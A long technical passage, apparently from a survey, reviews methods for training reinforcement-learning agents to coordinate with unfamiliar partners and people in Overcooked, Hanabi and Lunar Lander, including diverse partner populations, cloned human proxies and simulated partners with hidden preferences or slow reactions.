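The simplest way to build a population is to train each agent separately in self-play and let chance determine its habits. Training the agents together works less well. Strouse, McKee and colleagues point out in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) that agents with a shared reward have an incentive to play alike, so a population that learns together loses its variety.

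Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, worked as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, varying only the random seed that sets each network's starting values.
2. Save a copy of each agent before training, when it reaches half of its final reward, and at the end.
3. Freeze all 96 copies and train a new agent as the best response to them, drawing its partners with equal probability.

Partners trained from different random seeds provide different conventions, and copies saved during their training provide different levels of skill without further training. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

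Strouse and colleagues tested agents in Overcooked with partners they had not trained with. One partner was a human proxy, a program that imitates recorded human play. The table gives the average number of soups per episode across five kitchens.

| Test partner | All three copies | Fully trained copies only | Fully trained copies with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
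| Assorted self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

As Strouse and colleagues acknowledge, the result in the last row is not very surprising, because the full population includes untrained agents. The human proxy is a fairer test because it was new to every version, and adding the less skilled copies more than doubled the score with it. Adding them also tripled the number of training partners, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Varying the networks' design helped only when the less skilled copies were missing.

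### Rewarding partners for being different

Fictitious Co-Play leaves the variety of conventions to chance. If nearly every training run settles on going left, partners that go right will be rare or missing. Other methods from the same period directly rewarded differences among partners.

Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compared whole trajectories, the records of what happens in an episode. Their objective, TrajeDi, generalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far several probability distributions differ:

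JSD(p₁, …, pₙ) = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of the H(pᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a distribution is. If two agents always produce the same trajectory, the divergence is 0. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, each is perfectly predictable but their average is not, and the divergence reaches log 2, its maximum for two agents. The method trains the population for this divergence as well as for a high score, then finds a common best response to that population.

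In Hanabi, Lupu and colleagues started with agents whose training already discouraged some arbitrary choices. These agents averaged 23.65 out of 25 in cross-play. A best response to an ordinary pool of them scored 23.66, so the pool alone added almost nothing. With TrajeDi, the score rose to 24.09, which was 0.13 below the agents' self-play score.

Zhao and colleagues rewarded variety action by action. Their Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) takes the average policy of the population, π̄, and gives each agent the reward

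R(s, a) − α · log π̄(a | s)

R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and α sets the weight given to variety. An action that every agent always takes earns no bonus. If one agent in five always takes an action and the others never do, the bonus is 1.61α.

An agent can also earn this bonus by acting at random. Overcooked has six actions, so the entropy of the average policy cannot exceed log 6, or 1.792. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, Zhao and colleagues measured 0.988 without the bonus and 1.791 at the two highest values of α. Five agents that each stuck to one action in a given state could reach at most log 5, or 1.61, so some of the variety at those settings came from random actions, which give an agent little practice with different conventions.

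The second part of MEP ranks partners by how badly the agent scores with them and trains the agent more often with the harder ones. In a population of five, for example, the hardest partner might appear in 33% of episodes and the easiest in 7%. This replaces the equal prior with one that favours difficult partners, so the agent gives up some of its average score for a better result in the worst case. With human proxies, MEP outscored Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi in all five kitchens, and it needed half as many separately trained agents as Fictitious Co-Play.

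### Training partners to be incompatible

Two cooks can move differently and still work together perfectly well. From 2023, several methods therefore looked for partners that fail with each other. LIPO (Learning Incompatible Policies), by Rujikorn Charakorn and colleagues, trains policies that, as Sriraman and colleagues put it, are incompatible with each other yet individually optimal in self-play. In simplified form, each policy πᵢ maximises

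J(πᵢ, πᵢ) − λ · J(πᵢ, πⱼ)

where πⱼ is the other member of the population that it works with best, and λ is the weight on incompatibility. In a single round of the left-right game, once one partner goes left, a second left-going partner earns 1 − λ and a right-going one earns 1. The objective therefore fills the gap that chance might leave. A harmless change in timing earns nothing.

BRDiv (Best-Response Diversity), by Arrasy Rahman and colleagues, trains each partner along with its own best response. It favors partners that score well with their own best response and badly with the best responses to other partners. An agent trained with this population therefore has to learn several responses.

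A policy can exploit these objectives by recognising strangers and sabotaging the task to lower its score with them. For instance, it might open with a secret handshake and refuse to cook if the other player doesn't return it. An agent would learn little about real conventions from such partners. CoMeDi, by Bidipta Sarkar, Andy Shih and Dorsa Sadigh, counters this with mixed play, in which an episode begins with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners and ends in self-play. The policy earns reward for the final part, which it would lose if it treated signs of a stranger as a cue to stop cooperating.

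Sriraman and colleagues use the same idea to define conventions. Two policies belong to the same convention if, when paired, they score no more than a small amount ε below the lower of their self-play scores, and to different conventions if they score at least a larger amount δ below it. This definition is close to Lewis's requirement of a rival regularity that people can't follow at the same time as the existing one, but it leaves out people's expectations of one another.

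However much frozen partners differ, each keeps to its own habits, so the agent learns only to follow. Sriraman and colleagues give the example of two people who each speak several languages, some of them in common. They may try a few before settling on the one that works best for both. An agent whose training partners each spoke only one language would never learn to try a better one. ConventionPlay therefore trains the final agent with both frozen partners and partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others. In simple matching tasks, it helped most when some conventions earned higher rewards than others.

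### Varying the kitchen instead of the cook

All these methods vary the partner and usually keep the task fixed. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did the opposite. If S(π, π′, m) is the score of two policies in task m, the two objectives are

Partner population: average over partners πᵢ of S(πᵢ, π, m)

Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC): average over tasks m of S(π, π, m)

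In CEC, the agent's only partner is a copy of itself, but the task changes from one episode to the next.

The first experiment used a game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score when they stand on different green squares. Agents from separate self-play runs often headed for the same square. Fictitious Co-Play did better than self-play on the grid it had trained on, but failed when the squares or starting positions moved. Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) had not trained on the original grid, yet it scored higher there than Fictitious Co-Play. Its score of 0.931 was close to the 0.955 of an agent that always responded perfectly.

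Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. They left the five standard kitchens out of CEC's training and trained every method for 3 billion steps. CEC still had a higher average cross-play score over those five than methods trained in each one. In 100 other new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T (a self-play method that adds random actions to the partner's behaviour) scored zero. Extra training in one standard kitchen improved CEC's cross-play there but made it worse in new ones.

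Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent trained in a single kitchen learns sequences like "move to the third cell from the left and interact", which fail when anything changes, while an agent trained in many kitchens has to learn what cooking the soup involves. Alternatively, all the CEC agents may have happened to share a convention, such as always walking clockwise, which would raise their cross-play scores without making them flexible. To test this, Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods. They then treated the choice of method as a game, and the results still favoured CEC or the version of CEC with extra practice.

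### Blocking part of the kitchen

A designer may not be able to generate new tasks at will. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, leave the task alone and penalise a partner for coming near certain states:

R̃ = R − α · Σ 1 ÷ (distance from s̃ + ε)

The sum runs over the blocked states s̃, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The partner has to find another way to do the task. In the left-right game, a large enough penalty on the left would produce the missing right-going partner.

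State-Blocked Coordination trains two policies side by side. The first takes the blocked states, which carry a penalty, as input and learns to work around them. The second is the agent itself, which gets no information about the penalties and earns the ordinary reward. It plays with copies of itself half the time and with the first policy the other half. Blocking the only pile of plates would make a partner useless, so the method also estimates how much each block lowers the expected score and gradually avoids the most damaging ones.

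Kang and colleagues compared methods in Overcooked and in a game where four agents must reach four different squares. The agents can be assigned to the squares in 24 ways, so separate training runs are likely to settle on different assignments. The table gives average cross-play scores.

| Method | Four squares | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
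| Self-play | 77 | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 236 | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| MEP | 128 | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| CEC | – | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 957 | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

In the four-squares game, every method scored over 940 in self-play, but only State-Blocked Coordination came close to that with strangers. Its score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38 when it trained without the partners that avoid blocked states, and to 69 when it trained without copies of itself. Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each environment but used the official implementations of the others, so some of its lead may be due to tuning.

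The rest of the table also conflicts with earlier results. Fictitious Co-Play beats MEP in every column and CEC in three of the four kitchens. Kang and colleagues gave CEC a hundred times as much training as Fictitious Co-Play, so a lack of training doesn't explain CEC's lower scores. These rankings seem to depend on implementation details that nobody has isolated, and small differences between methods deserve little weight.

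### Unfamiliar conventions or unfamiliar states?

A more basic problem is that cross-play in Overcooked may not measure coordination very well. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that agents fail with strangers there mainly because the strangers lead them into states that never came up in the agents' training.

They illustrate the difference with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob has to guess the animal from the bulb, and he could do this with any Alice without a convention. But a Bob who trained with a single Alice has seen only the bulbs she lit, and he fails when a new Alice presses another button. A Bob who trained with an Alice who acts randomly gets a perfect score with every partner.

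To test the idea in Overcooked, they trained ten agents in self-play but changed where the episodes began. At intervals, they let the agents play with each other and saved every tenth state. Each agent then continued in self-play, starting episodes from a random selection of those states. No two agents learned together, so they could not agree on anything.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with itself | Ordinary self-play, with strangers | Varied starting states, with itself | Varied starting states, with strangers |
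|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The varied starting states closed 87% of the gap between how well agents did with themselves and with strangers in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. In the other two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already did almost as well with strangers as with themselves.

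This is strong evidence that unfamiliar states explain much of the failure. But Gessler and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the method nearly closes the gap in every kitchen. The saved states also contain traces of other agents' habits, such as a plate left on an unusual counter, so the agents did learn something about what strangers do.

The success of CEC fits the objection, because its agents never train with a different partner but see an enormous range of situations. The gains from Fictitious Co-Play may also come partly from the odd situations that unskilled partners create. These gains are still useful, since people create odd situations too, but they don't show that an agent has learned to recognise a partner's convention.

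To test that, Gessler and colleagues designed kitchens with more than one recipe, in which some agents can't see which soup to make. In Grounded Coordination, the informed agent can reveal the recipe by pressing a button, which carries a penalty. In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the agents learn whether each delivery was correct and can use that to work out a code. In Demo Cook, an agent has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses. Self-play agents scored roughly 145 to 195 when paired with themselves. The table shows average scores with strangers, which can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

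| Kitchen | Self-play | Varied starting states | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 13 |

Varied starting states no longer come close to solving the problem. Fictitious Co-Play does better in the first four kitchens, which suggests that an agent learns something from training with different partners that it doesn't learn from varied starting states. But its scores are low and vary widely between pairings, and in Demo Cook it did poorly even when paired with itself. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population and suggest a larger one might help.

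The four-squares game gives some further support for varied partners, because its possible conventions do conflict. But Kang and colleagues didn't compare against varied starting states, so it's unclear how much of their gain that simpler method would have achieved.

### Populations that learn to communicate

The other objection comes from research on agents that invent a language. Larger human communities tend to develop more systematic languages, and researchers hoped that larger populations of agents would too, but the results were mostly disappointing. Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, traced the problem to how the agents are usually trained.

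In their game, a sender sees an object x and sends a message m, and a receiver picks the object out from a set. The agents learn together, with different senders and receivers paired in each round. If every receiver hears every sender, the best receiver is

ρ(x | m) ∝ π̄(m | x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is how often object x comes up and π̄ is the average of the senders' policies. The receiver is again a Bayesian whose prior is the population. Every receiver converges on this rule, so the senders in effect face one listener, and the training objective has the same form however many senders there are. The senders also have no reason to adopt a common language, because if one says "dog" and another says "chien", the receivers learn both words.

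To see what happens with new partners, Michel and colleagues arranged 20 sender-receiver pairs in a ring and trained each one only with its neighbours. In a game with photographs, receivers understood senders they had trained with 97% of the time and other senders 5% of the time.

To remedy this, they trained each receiver only with its own sender. Senders still earned reward when neighbouring receivers understood them, but those receivers could no longer learn another sender's language, so the senders had to converge. Accuracy with new partners rose to 96%. In a second game, with objects made of abstract attributes, it rose only from 8% to 40%. Larger populations also developed more systematic languages, an effect almost absent under the usual training. Barr's simulated agents, which did arrive at a shared system, likewise each had a single rule for matching meanings and signals.

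These findings are evidence against expecting a shared convention to appear just because a population is large. They are weaker evidence against Fictitious Co-Play and similar methods, which aim to train one agent that can work with many conventions. A receiver that understands both "dog" and "chien" is a good ad hoc teammate. It fails with a distant sender because it met no one similar in training, just as the left-going agent fails with its first right-going partner.

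Human communities differ from these populations in other ways. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions behind the usual training: every agent appears equally often, everyone can meet everyone, all agents are built and trained alike, and no agent knows which partner it is facing. In the tangram experiment, by contrast, people could see when their partner had changed, and they lengthened their descriptions in response.

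## Simulated human partners

Random seeds, diversity bonuses and blocked states make training partners differ from one another but don't make them behave like people. Designers who want human-like partners can copy recorded human play, assume that people are consistent and fairly competent, give simulated partners their own preferences, or limit how quickly and accurately those partners perceive and act.

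### Copying recorded play

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem. A network takes in the state of the game and gives each possible action a probability. Training then minimises the average over all recorded moves of

−log P(the action the person took | state)

If the network gave the person's action a probability of 0.8, the penalty is 0.22. If it gave 0.1, the penalty is 2.30.

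To build clones for Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues collected 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen from pairs of people. Because they had so little data, they gave the network 64 hand-picked features, such as the position of the nearest onion, instead of the whole kitchen. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

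Carroll and colleagues split the recordings in half and trained a clone on each half. The agent trained with one clone and was tested with the other, which stood in for a person, so it couldn't succeed by memorising its test partner. But both clones were made by the same method from the same small set of recordings, and the researchers accept that the training clone is probably closer to the test clone than to a real person. Tests with clones therefore favour agents that trained with clones. For this reason, Liang, Chen and colleagues leave such agents out of their own clone-based tests in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024).

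The effect of an inaccurate clone depends on how the agent uses it. Agents that learned a best response to the training clone by trial and error still did well with the test clone. A planning program that treated the training clone's predictions as exact got stuck in loops with the test clone.

These clones also blend many players into one. Suppose half of people always walk clockwise around a counter and the other half always walk anticlockwise. A clone that sees only the current state will pick each direction with equal probability on every lap. It will walk ten laps in the same direction only about once in 500 tries, whereas a real person would do so every time. An agent that trains with this clone never learns that it can predict a person's direction from their first lap.

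### Human proxies for Hanabi

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, had far more data, with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi from the website hanab.live. Their benchmark, AH2AC2, has two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games. The proxies have a memory, so their moves can depend on everything that has happened in the game.

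Cloning alone produced fragile players. In this version of Hanabi, a team that loses all three lives scores 0. When clones played with copies of themselves, this happened in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games. Cloned players often fail in this way because a small mistake leads to a position that people rarely reach, where the recordings offer little guidance. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued training the clones in self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play:

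loss = (1 − λ) · (loss for poor play) + λ · D(clone ‖ proxy)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the clone and the proxy have identical action probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The weight λ determines how closely the proxy must match the clone.

After this training, fewer than 0.4% of games ended in a score of 0. The two-player proxies averaged 22.8 points in self-play and correctly predicted 63% of human moves in games they had not seen, 3 to 8 percentage points below the clones. They also gave hints about as often as people did, but a similar hint rate is fairly weak evidence of human-like play, because two players can hint equally often and mean different things by their hints. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation would be games with people, which they leave to future work.

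AH2AC2 keeps the proxies on a server and limits each registered entry to 1,000 games so that researchers can't tailor agents to the proxies. Entrants can train on only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games. The table shows some of the two-player results.

| Agent | Human games used | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.0 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.4 |
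| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.0 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 1,858 | 12.8 |
| Self-play | none | 10.2 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.1 |
| Best response to a clone of the full data | 101,096 | 22.6 |

Off-belief learning, which controls how much hidden meaning an agent reads into its partner's moves, beat every method that used the small set of human games. An agent trained as a best response to a clone of human play did even better, but it used the full set. Its result is an upper bound and not a fair comparison, because the simulated human partners were built from the same recordings.

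Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model, over 100 games. With two players, a written description of the community's conventions raised its average score from 5.4 to 9.9. With three players, the description made almost no difference (14.6 compared with 14.4). Much stronger language models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

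The proxies represent a single community, because all the recorded games follow the H-Group conventions, a collection of techniques that players on the site learn and combine. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans*, point out that this community publishes and teaches its conventions, so its games show taught play rather than typical human play. The games available to entrants are also unusually good. The two-player ones average 23.4 points, compared with 18.5 in Fukushima and Puphal's broader sample from the same site. An agent that does well with the proxies has learned one community's conventions, and may do no better than before with players from another.

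Dizdarević and colleagues argue that because the proxies remember the game so far, they can take account of a partner who follows a different convention. But the proxies have had little chance to learn how people respond to such a partner, because they learned from games between members of the community and then from games with copies of themselves. They also keep no memory from one game to the next, so they would treat an agent the same way in its thousandth game as in its first.

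### Drawing partners from a distribution

A designer without recordings can start from the assumption that people mostly do what earns them reward. Suppose somebody can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but she has taken route A four days in a row. In the standard model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(β · total reward of τ)

where β determines how reliably people choose the best option. Under this model, each walk along route A is a separate mistake, so the model still predicts route B for the fifth day.

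Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, applied the same formula to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. A person now has one policy and keeps to it, so each action is evidence about what she will do next. If she has taken route A for four days, the model predicts that she will take it again.

The formula also needs a starting weight for each policy, before reward comes in. Laidlaw and Dragan used a Dirichlet distribution with a weight of α = 0.2 on each action in each state. If there are two equally good ways around an obstacle, reward favours neither, and the prediction simplifies to

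P(she goes right next time) = (α + times she went right) ÷ (2α + times observed)

This probability is 0.50 before the first observation, 0.86 after she goes right once and 0.92 after she goes right twice. With α = 1, the formula would be the same as CHAI's for a stranger's use of a word, except that it counts one person's repeated choices instead of the members of a community.

There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that takes the state and a random vector z and returns action probabilities. Each z corresponds to one policy, and training rewards the network for policies that score well and differ from one another. They then generated thousands of games with these policies and used the games to train a second network to predict a player's next action from the game so far.

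Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing in three kitchens. Boltzmann rationality predicted no better than random guessing. The new model predicted almost as well as a behavioural clone without being trained on any human games. Its only human data was what the player had done so far in a game of less than three minutes. It had to be given the reward, and it assumes that people play fairly well.

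Better predictions led to better cooperation, at least with a cloned human proxy. Agents trained with partners drawn from the new distribution outscored those trained with Boltzmann partners. Surprisingly, giving the agents a memory made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train. Another possible explanation is that a clone blends several players, so its habits are weaker than a real person's and remembering them helps less.

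The distribution gives two equally rewarding policies the same probability. Before the first move, a partner who keeps left is therefore as likely under it as one who keeps right, even in a country where everybody keeps right. Designers can use it as a prior over a partner's competence and consistency, but they have to get the conventions from another source.

Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation), learns to simulate partners from recorded games by people, simulated agents or both. An encoder network reads a whole game and summarises one player's style as a vector z. A decoder network receives z and the game so far and predicts the player's next action. Training also keeps the values of z close to a standard normal distribution, so a designer can draw a new z at random and get a plausible partner. In each training episode, the agent meets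 a partner with a new z that stays fixed until the end, so a partner that walks clockwise can keep doing so.

Liang and colleagues assumed that a designer would have only 20 to 50 human games. They trained the networks on games between simulated agents, adjusted them with the human games, and then drew partners from

z ~ N(z̄, I)

where z̄ is the average style in the human games and I keeps the spread of styles the same as before. This moves the prior towards people, but it assumes that human styles surround a single centre. If half of the players walk clockwise and half anticlockwise, z̄ may describe a style that nobody has.

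GAMMA can blend the styles in its data but may not produce one that is missing. In a kitchen that allowed onion and tomato soup, Liang and colleagues generated training data with CoMeDi, the method that uses mixed play to discourage sabotage. None of the CoMeDi partners used tomatoes, and neither did the partners GAMMA learned from them. GAMMA was more successful with better data, including in a trial with 80 people. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) combines a similar generative model with an agent that works out its teammate's strategy during play and adjusts to it.

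### Partners with hidden preferences

People may also want something other than the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a kitchen in which players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play population learned to make onion soup, and so did the agent that trained with them. When its partner fetched tomatoes, the agent added onions to the same pot, which made the soup worthless.

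In their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the agent maximises the game's reward while its partner maximises a private one, a weighted sum of events:

R_w = w₁ · (event 1) + w₂ · (event 2) + …

Suppose a partner loses 10 points for every onion it picks up and gains 20 for every soup delivered (the figures are invented). A three-onion soup is worth −10 to this partner and a tomato soup is worth 20, so the partner will walk farther to get tomatoes.

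The method draws many sets of weights at random and, for each set, trains a partner together with an agent until neither can gain much by changing its own policy. It then discards partners whose games contain nearly the same events as another partner's, and trains the final agent with the rest. Yu and colleagues report that the resulting agent scored higher than the alternatives when paired with cloned, scripted and human partners.

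They also prove that for any policy a non-adaptive person might follow, some hidden reward makes that policy a best response. A hidden reward that is always zero is enough to make this true, because every policy is then a best response. The proof therefore doesn't show that the method will find the preferences people actually have, which depends on whether the designer has listed the right events.

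In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) object that hand-designed rewards build the designer's biases into the partners. They prefer to vary limits such as reaction time, which psychologists can measure more easily than hidden preferences. But slow reactions don't explain a preference such as a dislike of onions, so the two approaches cover different kinds of human behaviour.

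### Partners with slow reactions and imperfect perception

Simmons and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They split the controls so that the agent fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters. Neither can land the craft alone, and both earn the same reward.

The simulated partners pursue the ordinary reward, but they see the craft late and their key presses take effect late. Each delay is the sum of two random draws:

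delay = Normal(μ, σ) + Exponential(τ)

The exponential part occasionally produces a much longer delay, like a lapse of attention. Before training, every partner gets its own values of μ, drawn uniformly from ranges based on research into human reactions. The game runs at 50 frames per second, so one frame lasts 20 milliseconds (ms).

| Delay | What it represents | Range of μ | σ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
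| Processing | Seeing and deciding | 80–110 ms | 12 ms | 30 ms |
| Mechanical | Pressing the key | 60–80 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Refractory | Recovering before the next action | 120–150 ms | 20 ms | 30 ms |

The program redraws all three delays at the start of each episode and whenever the partner commits to a new key press. The partner's observations lag behind the game by its processing delay. When the partner chooses an action, the game carries it out after the mechanical delay, and every press lasts at least 80 ms. The partner must then wait out the refractory period before starting another action. Releasing a key doesn't trigger new delays, because stopping an action takes less mental effort than starting one.

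The partners also miss small changes. According to Weber's law, people notice a change once it exceeds a roughly constant fraction of what they are looking at. Each partner gets a random number p between 0 and 1, which sets its fractions for speed and tilt:

Fraction for speed: 0.07 + 0.04p
Fraction for tilt: 0.045 + 0.035p

A partner with a low p is therefore good at noticing both. It notices a change in vertical or horizontal speed once the change since the last speed it noticed reaches the fraction times that last speed, or 0.02 if that is larger. With p = 0.5, the fraction is 0.09, so if the last speed it noticed was 0.50 in the game's units, it keeps seeing 0.50 until the change reaches 0.045. Slow changes add up, so the partner eventually notices them.

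For tilt, the threshold is the fraction times (1 + the last tilt noticed, in radians). Because people judge angles better near vertical and horizontal, the program halves the threshold within 10 degrees of either and quarters it within 2 degrees. The same partner would notice a tilt of about 0.9 degrees from upright.

### How human are the constrained partners?

To compare the partners with people, Simmons and colleagues asked 20 colleagues and acquaintances of colleagues who were new to the game to land the craft alone ten times each. They described each player by 22 features, such as how long they held the keys, and measured the distance between groups as

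E(X, Y) = 2 · E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

On the right-hand side, E stands for an average, X and X′ are two random members of one group, and Y and Y′ are two random members of the other. The formula takes the typical difference between the groups and subtracts the differences within each. It gives 0 if the groups have identical distributions.

The distance between the constrained partners and the human group was 4.12, compared with 7.41 for agents without the limits. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average (95% interval 0.57 to 3.03). So the limits made the agents more human-like, but still distinguishable from people. The exact distances are uncertain because each half had only ten people.

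| | People | Constrained partners | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time with no key pressed | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Time taken to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

The last row is odd because the constrained partners correct a tilt in less time than their processing and mechanical delays normally take together (140 to 190 ms). They must often decide on the correction before the craft reaches the tilt at which the measurement starts. One likely reason is that the program filters the partner's view of the tilt but not of how fast the tilt is changing, a gap that Simmons and colleagues acknowledge. The partner can use the rate of change to work out the tilt it isn't supposed to see.

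People also varied more than the constrained partners in some respects. The standard deviation of main-engine presses was 171 ms between people and 49 ms between partners. Since everybody played alone, the comparison can't show whether the partners respond to a teammate as people do.

### Do these partners make better training partners?

Simmons and colleagues trained agents with 45 constrained partners and compared these agents with others trained by Fictitious Co-Play, by population-based training (where each agent learns with frozen members of the same population), or by ordinary training of two agents together. They tested all the agents with new partners of all four kinds.

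Agents trained with constrained partners averaged 203.4 with new constrained partners and 266.6 with the other three kinds. Agents from the other methods did worse with kinds of partner they had not trained with. Fictitious Co-Play agents, for example, fell from 280.1 to 232.6. This looks like strong evidence that training with constrained partners builds more general skills.

But constrained partners are the hardest to work with for every agent. Agents that train with them will therefore find the other partners easier, while all other agents are tested with the hardest partners, among others. The next table, calculated from the paper's averages, shows the same comparison for every agent.

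| Agent's training | With constrained partners | With the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203 | 267 |
| Population-based training | 193 | 271 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 183 | 265 |
| Two agents together | 174 | 246 |

Every agent improves by at least 60 points, and the agents trained with constrained partners improve the least. The rise from 203.4 to 266.6 therefore mostly reflects how difficult the partners are. The agents in the lower three rows have a small advantage in the last column because it includes the kind of partner they trained with.

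The fairest comparison uses only kinds of partners that neither agent trained with. On that test, agents trained with constrained partners scored 4.5 points below those from population-based training and 4.0 points above those from Fictitious Co-Play. Both differences could be due to chance. They beat agents from ordinary joint training by 27.5 points. Simmons and colleagues describe the result as parity with the population methods.

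Training with constrained partners could still help agents coordinate with people, if people are more like constrained partners than like the other kinds. Simmons and colleagues plan to test this with 100 people, who will each play with all four kinds of agent. The study will also test whether the agents rank the same with human partners as they do in cross-play.

### Partners who learn

Limits on perception and reaction affect how well a partner carries out a plan, but they don't determine which convention the partner expects or what would make it switch to another. A partner can react slowly and still adopt a new convention after one mismatch, or react quickly and never give up the old one. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt to their partners and say that their method is meant for the first few encounters.

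The other simulators also leave out how partners learn during play. They keep a partner's hidden preferences or value of z fixed for the whole episode. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people learned an agent's habits as they played and adapted to them, for example by staying out of its way when it kept to one route. Agents trained with a clone couldn't learn to take advantage of this.

Training with partners who never change can teach an agent the wrong response. In the five-round game of left and right, an agent that switched sides after a failure did well with people who each kept to one side. The table also includes people who, like the agent, switch after a failure, with half of all people assumed to start on the left.

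| Agent | Points with people who never change | Points with people who switch after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Goes left, then switches after each failure | 4.5 | 2.5 |

If both players switch after every failure, a pair that fails to coordinate in the first round also fails in the other four, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. An agent that never switches does better, because the pair coordinates once the person switches.

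CHAI describes how people might make such adjustments, but Hawkins and colleagues' simulated speakers and listeners play only with one another. None of the simulators above trains or tests an agent with partners who revise their beliefs about that agent and about the community at the same time. ConventionPlay comes closest because its partners can adapt to some conventions, but their behaviour comes from training for reward rather than from a model of how people learn.

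### A sketch of a partner who learns conventions

The following example uses invented figures to illustrate how a designer could build a simulator for the problem of which side to pass on.

1. **Draw a community.** Choose the share of its members who keep right, for example by drawing it uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. **Draw a partner.** Let the partner observe some members of the community before it meets the agent. Say it has met eight and seven of them kept right. By the formula for strangers in CHAI, it expects a newcomer to keep right with probability (1 + 7) ÷ (2 + 8) = 0.80.
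3. **Play a round.** The partner usually picks the side it expects the agent to pick. Reaction delays and perceptual limits can be added at this point without changing its beliefs.
4. **Update the partner-specific belief.** Suppose the partner thinks that people follow their own rule nine times in ten. If the agent goes left, the partner's belief that the agent keeps right falls from 0.80 to 0.31. After a second left it falls to 0.05.
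5. **Update the population-level belief.** The partner now expects the next newcomer to keep right with probability (8 + 0.05) ÷ 11 = 0.73, compared with 0.80 before.
6. **Change the agent or the partner.** If the partner meets another agent, it keeps its belief about the community and starts a new partner-specific belief. If the agent meets another partner, that partner comes from the same community or from a new one.

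The designer would train the agent to maximize its average score across many communities and partners. The agent could then learn when to follow a partner's convention and when to keep its own behavior fixed and let the partner adapt. People may also expect machines to have habits of their own. The designer could model this by adding the layer for social groups from Hawkins and colleagues' team experiment, with agents as one of the groups.

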